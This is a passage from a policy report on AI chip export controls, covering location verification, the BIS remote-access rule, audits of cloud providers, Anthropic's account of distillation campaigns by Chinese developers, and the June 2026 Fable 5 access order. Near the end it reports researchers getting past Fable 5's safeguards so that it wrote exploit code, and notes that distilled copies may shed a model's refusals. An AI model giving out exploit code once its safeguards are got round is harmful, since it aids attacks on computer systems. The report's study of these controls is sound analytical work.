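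Chips cannot respond to pings while they are boxed, so pings miss diversion during shipping and storage. Manufacturers used to send employees to follow the crates, which was expensive and open to abuse, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. American authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

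### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, is the most thorough comparison of these methods. It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, including satellite, network-based and ping-based methods. It evaluates whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS start by accepting any method that meets the criteria, which for now are only these two.

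Mail-in inspections resemble random returns, which Avellar and Grunewald rate "high". They and CSET probably disagree less about the risks than about how much risk is acceptable. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that owners might send in a disguised or fake chip, but they count a method as effective if it makes cheating harder or more expensive, and they assume trained staff will examine what arrives. A government that can't train such staff should give more weight to CSET's verdict.

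CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform pings in any of them. The scenarios all share one model's assumptions, so their number is weaker evidence than it sounds, but the result is plausible. Each inspection costs about as much as the last, while a network of servers can ping one more chip for almost nothing. For example, if an inspection costs $20,000 and the network costs $12.5 million a year, the same money would pay for 625 inspections. If the chips are spread over 2,000 sites, inspectors would reach fewer than a third of the sites once a year, while the servers could ping every connected chip every day.

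CSET still wants inspections as a supplement, mainly to follow up on suspicious pings. It expects location verification to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but considers it impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter. It also considers the limitations of pings serious. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small delays in the network or the chip quickly use up that margin.

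Earlier estimates of the cost differ. Brass and Aarne's 2024 paper estimated less than $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. Avellar and Grunewald attribute higher figures to the same two researchers, with under $1 million for the chips' software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The lower estimate may assume a much smaller network. The higher one is safer for planning and is still small, since $12.5 million would buy a little over 400 chips at $30,000 each.

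### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has a tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as optional software that helps data centres monitor the health of their chips, and it has been generally available since May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

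On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Customers will be able to use the tool to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, and Nvidia will continue its own checks at customers' sites. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far.

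Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date and did not list the chips it covers, according to Voltgrid News, and it disclosed no penalties for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool works with Hopper chips such as the H100, but supports signed proof of identity only on Blackwell and newer chips. Developers have pinged H100s successfully in a simple prototype, so Nvidia could perhaps extend signed proof to older chips.

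The requirement also depends on the kind of customer, so a front company might avoid installing the software by calling itself a reseller or a research institute instead of a cloud provider. And because customers install the software themselves, Nvidia or BIS can notice a missing report only if it knows which chips should be sending them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsor it in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. As introduced, the bill would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

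The Senate included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the final version, and that he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

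The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose pings, but it could instead choose periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists statements by the companies as another option. If the department accepts such statements, the law will add little to the end-use statements that exporters already collect.

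Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two reasonable criticisms. "Periodic" audits need not be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them. A year is also a long time when AI is changing so fast, though the department can act sooner.

### Objections from industry and Beijing

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to call the requirements infeasible for its newest chips. "Untested" is still fair, because nobody has tested a ping network on hundreds of thousands of chips whose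 owners are trying to defeat it.

Both the industry and Beijing also object that a tracking feature could become a security hole, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Act, replies that the software would reveal only a chip's approximate region and could not show what the chip is computing. Nvidia says its own tool has no kill switch and can only read data, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers*.

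These assurances address concerns about spying better than concerns about poor security. Lava could find the B300s only because their owners had left another Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet. Lava also found a flaw that let outsiders crash that tool, which Nvidia has fixed. A feature that only signs a random number should be easier to secure than a full monitoring program, and publishing its code would let buyers check it. Beijing's suspicion will be harder to remove, since some American researchers have proposed chips that stop working outside their permitted region.

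Suspicion could also reduce American companies' sales. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He expects chip buyers to react the same way, and points to Huawei's rising sales. But those sales were in China, where American chips face separate restrictions from both governments, so they are weak evidence of what a buyer in Malaysia would do. The satellite rule also made sales harder, whereas a location check could make it easier for BIS to approve chip sales.

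The Center for AI Safety Action Fund relies on that last point when it argues that verification would let BIS approve more exports without accepting more smuggling. That argument is also the main reply to complaints that verification burdens honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, says in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that customers who had already passed screening now face a new layer of compliance, but that he would gladly install Nvidia's tool if it helped get their chips approved. The complaint will be justified if BIS approves licences no faster for customers who accept verification.

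### Location without user or purpose

Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which would report the same location whether it was running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

A chip's location also doesn't identify its owner. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose and one of Nvidia's "preferred partners", has a Chinese-owned parent. If its chips are in California, a ping will confirm that they are in the United States. BIS would need company records to find the parent, and rental contracts or usage logs to find out who is using the chips.

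A good location result doesn't show who is using the chips. Suppose BIS pings all 20,000 chips at a Malaysian data centre and confirms that every one is in the right place. BIS can then rule out large-scale smuggling from that site. But a Chinese developer could still rent 15,000 of the chips over a network and get most of the benefit of owning them, without changing the result of any ping.

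## Controlling rented computing power

Location checks can't detect rentals because the chips don't move. Rentals also remained largely outside American chip controls until November 2026 because BIS had advised that a cloud provider exports nothing. A Chinese company that could not buy a B200 chip could therefore rent one in a third country. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Chinese customers have also reserved capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

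BIS had already discouraged some rentals. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement on chips supplied to data centres that train AI models for Chinese companies. BIS treated such sales as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Many companies still believed ordinary commercial rentals were lawful. The remote-access rule changed that on 19 November 2026.

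### When a rental triggers a licence

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre in any foreign country if the sender has "knowledge" that rentals there give companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips involved. The requirement depends on the data centre's customers, not the size of the shipment, so sending even one more server to a data centre above the threshold requires a licence, apparently even if the data centre will rent that server to a local bank.

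A provider can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which pool their resources and workloads. A digital link is enough for data centers to count as linked, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the listed countries. Access provided "for" such a company counts too. Holland & Knight explains that this includes a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has four customers:

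| Customer | H100s rented | Does it count toward the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | 2,000 | No |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company | 500 | Yes, because of its parent |
| Japanese company training a model for a Chinese developer | 300 | Yes, because of whom it works for |
| Chinese shopping site that only ranks products | 400 | Probably not, if the exporter reports it to BIS |

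Neither the subsidiary nor the Japanese company would cross the threshold alone, but together they rent 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP, so a seller that knows about both needs a licence. WilmerHale's summary implies that BIS adds such customers together, but a seller close to the threshold should ask BIS first.

No licence exceptions apply, and BIS will review applications case by case. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that BIS has not stated what factors it will consider and expects about a hundred more applications a year.

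The rule also applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre that serves local firms takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country. The operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Foreign data centres run by American companies get no exemption. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient about this duty.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, as shopping and video sites do. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), the computing power must serve no other purpose, and systems that include generative models don't qualify. This exemption could cover a lot of chips. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue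 from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that a broad reading would create a loophole "you can drive a Mack truck through". Outsiders can't easily check a claim of exclusive use, because the same chips can rank videos and train a chatbot on the same day. BIS should be suspicious if a company's recommender filings cover far more chips than its recommendation traffic could need.

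Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may face export restrictions. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant", though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold. If the Johor sites still have the same tenants in March and few operators have applied for licences, the rule is failing.

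Rentals inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule, because the EAR define even an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, according to the National Law Review. A Chinese company could still rent 10,000 chips in Virginia. American authorities can get records from a provider in Virginia much more easily than from one in Johor, which is a reason to leave this route open. But the developer gets the same computing power either way, and ChinaTalk expects BIS to revisit the issue.

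### Two layers of customer checks

A chip seller usually can't see who rents computing power from its customers. Under an ordinary knowledge standard, this ignorance might protect the seller from liability, and a data centre with Chinese tenants would have good reason to tell its suppliers as little as possible.

The rule therefore sets up two layers of KYC. The data centre checks its tenants, including whether anyone based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The seller must then get enough information about those checks to show BIS. If the data centre won't or can't provide it, that is a red flag, which creates a presumption that the seller has "knowledge" of a prohibited use.

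The presumption puts the data centre at a disadvantage if it stays silent, and the data centre is usually the only party that knows the answer. Some honest operators will have promised their customers confidentiality, but they may still be able to satisfy a seller by describing their checks and reporting the total capacity that covered companies rent, without naming anyone.

False answers are a bigger problem. A data centre that denies having Chinese tenants may avoid the red flag it would raise by admitting that it can't identify a reseller's customers. Sellers that accept standard assurances will learn little. A careful seller would ask for ownership records for the largest tenants, ask whether each one is acting for someone else, and repeat the questions after delivery, because tenants change.

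The checks on control are stricter than the suspended Affiliates Rule, which is based only on ownership. If a Chinese company owns 40% of a tenant and can appoint its board, the data centre should find out and tell the seller. It is less clear whether that tenant's chips count toward the threshold, which the rule defines by headquarters and ultimate parent.

### What fits below the threshold

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to cross the threshold of 12 million TPP. With newer chips, 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough.

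This is a low threshold by BIS's past standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS advised exporters to pay attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100s need only about one megawatt.

A developer can still do useful work below it. The 16-bit peak of an H100 is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. If 757 H100s run at 40% of that rate for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, they perform

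757 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

That is roughly 70% of the 3.3 × 10^24 operations in the main training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading model when it came out in December 2024. The same chips would finish the run in about 127 days, or about 154 days at DeepSeek's own utilisation of about 33%. A Chinese company can therefore rent enough computing power to reproduce a good 2024 model in four or five months without anyone needing a licence under this threshold.

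Recent models need more. DePue estimates 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is at least three times the threshold if they are B200s. The threshold is also low enough to cover large deployments that only run finished models. Its main weakness is that it applies to each data centre or linked group separately, so each provider may be unaware of a customer's total. Chips at unconnected sites are poorly suited to training one large model, but they can run experiments or serve users.

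### Whether BIS can regulate a service

The rule's legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS can argue that it is regulating chips, and that its military end-use rule already makes a licence depend on how the buyer will use a product. This argument is fairly strong for new chips, which a supplier has to ship, but weaker for installed chips, which don't move or change owner when a new customer logs in. The EAR count a change of end use or end user as a transfer, but BIS earlier advised that a cloud customer receives no item. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences would provide relief from.

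Opponents can also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to cloud access. It passed the House but not the Senate, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. BIS had supported the bill, and Congress described it as an expansion of the agency's powers. Opponents will ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power. This is awkward for BIS but doesn't settle the matter, because agencies often seek a new law to remove doubt, and American courts usually treat an unpassed bill as weak evidence of what an older law means. The 2018 Act also exempts BIS from most of the usual court review of agency rules, so a judge may not consider whether BIS has the power until a company contests a penalty.

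BIS's 2023 licence requirement covers advanced chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Many companies thought this covered only chips delivered to such an entity. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement applies to such entities worldwide (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). In November, BIS said the wording had always included remote users who take more than 50% of a data centre's total compute, and it advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves.

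The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose one Chinese company rents from a data centre abroad:

| Data centre | Rented by the Chinese company | 2023 requirement, as BIS now reads it | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 (60%) | Licence needed | Not reached |
| 20,000 H100s | 5,000 (25%) | No licence needed | Crossed |
| 20,000 H100s | 12,000 (60%) | Licence needed | Crossed |

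BIS can fairly say that "for" is broader than "to". But its earlier advice supported the narrower reading, and its May 2025 policy statement singled out training that might support weapons or military intelligence, which would have been odd if the rentals were already illegal. BIS will find the broader reading hardest to defend against a company that relied on the published advice.

Nvidia has reportedly set a similar limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The instruction was reportedly verbal and applies only to new deals. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. The condition would keep Chinese customers below BIS's 50% test, but not necessarily below the new threshold. In a data centre with 20,000 H100s,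 they could still rent 9,800, about thirteen times as many as the threshold allows.

### How much Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from rentals reported in the press. For the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the chips that leading American AI companies use left about 11 million. Further deductions brought the total to 9 million. This is a ceiling and an unlikely value, because Chinese companies would have to rent every remaining chip to reach it. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

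| Estimate | Rented compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million |
| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | About 1 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | About 1 million, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027 |

The Institute for Progress figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute used them to argue for tighter limits on rentals, so its forecast probably shows what would happen without such limits.

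ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of China's compute fell from over a third in April to about a fifth in November. This doesn't mean Chinese companies rented less, because the estimated national total roughly doubled over the same period. If the 1.2 million rented is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million. ChinaTalk also calculates that the rented share is higher, at a third, for compute that China can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

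ChinaTalk finds that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute in Epoch AI's data on sites with probable Chinese tenants. Small or well-hidden rentals are less likely to appear in such data, so the three sites' true share is probably lower. Still, BIS could learn a good deal by examining them.

In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would set back China's frontier computing power by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in ChinaTalk's headline would therefore require stopping somewhat over half of rented compute. These delays are in computing power, and the delay in the quality of Chinese AI models could be shorter.

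In early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle backed out of a reported deal to lease Tencent 100,000 chips for five years, according to ChinaTalk. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget, at least 30 billion yuan, to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money, but none of the three has settled on an amount because they are waiting to see how strictly the United States enforces the rule. Chinese factories can't make enough chips to replace everything, and analysts expect total AI investment by China's cloud providers to slow. If that happens, the rule will have reduced Chinese computing power as well as changed where it comes from.

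### Megaspeed and Malaysia's disclosure plan

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how hard it is to tell a rental business from a smuggling route. Epoch AI included the company's missing chips in its smuggling estimate. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. According to ChinaTalk, the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed. ChinaTalk reports that Nvidia's board later reinstated him under pressure from President Trump.

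An investigation does not establish guilt, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe anyone had diverted Megaspeed's chips.

Whether Megaspeed broke the rules depends on facts that outsiders don't have. If it sent chips to China without a licence, it broke them under any interpretation. If it kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies before November 2026, it may not have broken any, unless those companies used more than half of a data centre and BIS's reading of the 2023 requirement is correct. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, it needed licences even to buy the chips.

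Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. These figures are more useful when compared. A site that imported 20,000 H100s should need about 25 megawatts when they are all running. If it never draws more than 15, many of the chips may be idle or elsewhere. Because so much of the known Chinese rental capacity is in Johor, Malaysia could do more than almost any other country to check for diversion. But the disclosures the minister described would not show who rents the chips.

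### Auditing what providers allot to customers

A provisioning audit compares the computing power a provider has with what it has allotted to each customer. BIS expects sellers to find out how a data centre checks its tenants, but the law firms' summaries of the rule mention no independent audit of what those tenants receive. King knows of no provider that tells the public or the US government how much computing power its Chinese customers rent in total.

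The simplest audit adds up chip-hours. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which could supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. The provider's invoices and its own use account for 17.3 million, so it reports that 20% of its capacity was idle. Its electricity records suggest that only 10% was idle. The difference is about 2.2 million chip-hours, equal to 1,000 H100s running for the whole period. That is more than the threshold, so the auditor should ask who used the unreported chip-hours.

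This works less well at larger sites. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a customer could cross the threshold with less than 1% of the chips, and an estimate based on electricity use is unlikely to be that precise. At the big Johor sites, an auditor would have to check the largest accounts one by one, comparing the provider's allocation logs with contracts and payments.

Resellers are the hardest accounts to audit. If a reseller rents 3,000 H100s, about four times the threshold, the provider's logs may show only the reseller's name. The auditor then needs the reseller's own records of which customers used the chips, and the provider can secure access to those records only by requiring it in the contract. Even complete records won't show that a customer is secretly working for someone else.

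An auditor can see who used how many chips, and when, without seeing customers' data or models. The timing may help to test a claimed exemption for recommender systems, because the load from ranking content rises and falls with users' daily habits, while a training run keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks. A steady load is a reason to ask more questions but doesn't prove a breach, since recommender systems need training too.

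BIS has no right to enter a Malaysian data centre, but it can refuse a licence to an operator that rejects an audit. It should choose the auditor itself, because auditors in Gujarat readily misreported pollution when factories hired them. But the operators most in need of an audit may never apply for a licence. To cover them, chip sellers could include a right to audit in their contracts and stop supplying any data centre that refuses an audit.

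## Controlling access to AI models

A developer that can't buy or rent enough chips to train a leading model may still be able to use another developer's model. Governments and AI companies can try to control access to the model's weights, its use through an interface such as a website or app, and the use of its outputs to train another model.

### Weights, access and outputs

| What to control | Who can observe it | Can the owner regain control later? |
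|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | The developer and any cloud provider that stores them | No, once someone else has a copy |
| Use through an interface | The developer, unless a reseller or cloud platform holds the customer's details | Yes, by closing the account |
| Outputs used for distillation | The developer sees what it sent, but only the recipient sees the training | No, because the recipient keeps the outputs |

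Governments see little of this directly and depend on what companies tell them.

An interface gives the owner the most control, because the weights stay on its own or its cloud provider's servers and every request goes through those servers. The owner can refuse a customer, limit requests or close an account within minutes. The owner has a much harder time knowing who the customer is and what the answers are for. A request for help with a program looks the same whether the customer needs the program or is collecting answers to train a rival model.

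### How companies restrict access

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes most of the measures that the company uses to protect Claude, its family of models. In rough order, they are:

1. A regional ban. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and gives national security as the reason.
2. An ownership test. The ban also covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Since September 2025 it has applied to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from a region where Anthropic doesn't sell.
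3. Identity checks. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups.
4. Detection of coordinated accounts. Software compares accounts with one another and looks for shared payment methods, matching timing and near-identical requests. One such request means nothing, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.
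5. Sharing of signals. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and the authorities, so that a customer banned by one company is easier for the next to recognise.

The ownership test resembles BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule and has a similar gap. An independent reseller with Chinese customers passes the test, so Anthropic has to find those customers through their traffic.

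Software that detects distillation also flags some honest customers. Suppose 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are collecting model outputs to train other models, and the software flags 99% of these accounts and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 24,750 distillers and 9,975 honest customers, so about 29% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest customers.

In September 2026, three US security agencies suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never find out. A customer whose account is closed can at least complain. Secret alteration may be harder for a distiller to counter, but a provider should require much stronger evidence before using it than before asking a customer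 for identification.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. In September, its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) names the seven as Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table gives the number of exchanges (a request and its answer) that Anthropic attributed to five of them.

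| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

The February campaigns together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding the two Alibaba totals could count some activity twice.

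In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Hardly any individual would send that many requests, but a company with a popular app built on Claude easily could, so volume alone can't identify a distiller.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted the timing of its product plans. The accounts attributed to Alibaba all used one fixed instruction, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). A shared instruction is good evidence that the accounts belonged to one effort, but it doesn't show who ran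 it.

Outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic on this, since it holds the logs. It also competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its claims have some outside support. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies, StepFun and five that are also on Anthropic's list. The agencies may have relied partly on what the American labs had told them, so their advisory can't be treated as fully independent confirmation. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them.

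None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's progress in AI. In June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, said in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and distils its own models. The dispute is about permission and fraudulent accounts, and a general defence of distillation doesn't address either.

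Anthropic says that Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as those of its Kimi model. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, one of the requests came from a probable member of China's armed forces, who asked about the behaviour of a person tracked by cameras in Chengdu. If this is true, Chinese officials have been sending sensitive material to an American company without knowing it. Beijing would then have its own reasons to stop the practice, and the accused companies could face trouble at home.

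### What distillation can transfer

Early research suggested that distillation mainly copied style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but closer tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building a better base model.

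Distillation works much better for step-by-step reasoning. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reports training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for the same base model when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead. This helps explain why American labs try to hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

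The result also helps in judging the size of the campaigns. If 800,000 good examples can improve a model that much, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges were far more than it needed for that purpose alone, and even a few hundred thousand could be useful. But distillation doesn't replace ordinary training. At an illustrative 2,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of DeepSeek-V3's training data. The US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. That may be right about the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason and use tools, but the earlier stages still take a great many chips.

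Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may transfer the original model's abilities without its restrictions. Semafor reports that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions, one in each pair about China. The DeepSeek model refused the sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to Beijing, and the new model mostly didn't. CTGT tested only one pair of models and sells distilled models itself, though not ones based on Chinese models. Its result fits Anthropic's warning that a distilled copy of Claude is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, but doesn't prove it, because CTGT didn't test refusals of dangerous requests.

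### The Fable 5 order

The labs' bans are private decisions, but in June 2026 the US government imposed an access embargo of its own. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government test their most powerful models before release. A week later, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

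Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Scoop*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required a licence to give any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, access to either version, inside or outside the United States. Reuters obtained the letter, in which Lutnick cited the risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). He didn't explain the specific problem, according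 to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everybody that night.

On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list included over 100 companies and agencies. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

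| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody | Over 100 approved US companies and agencies |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations |

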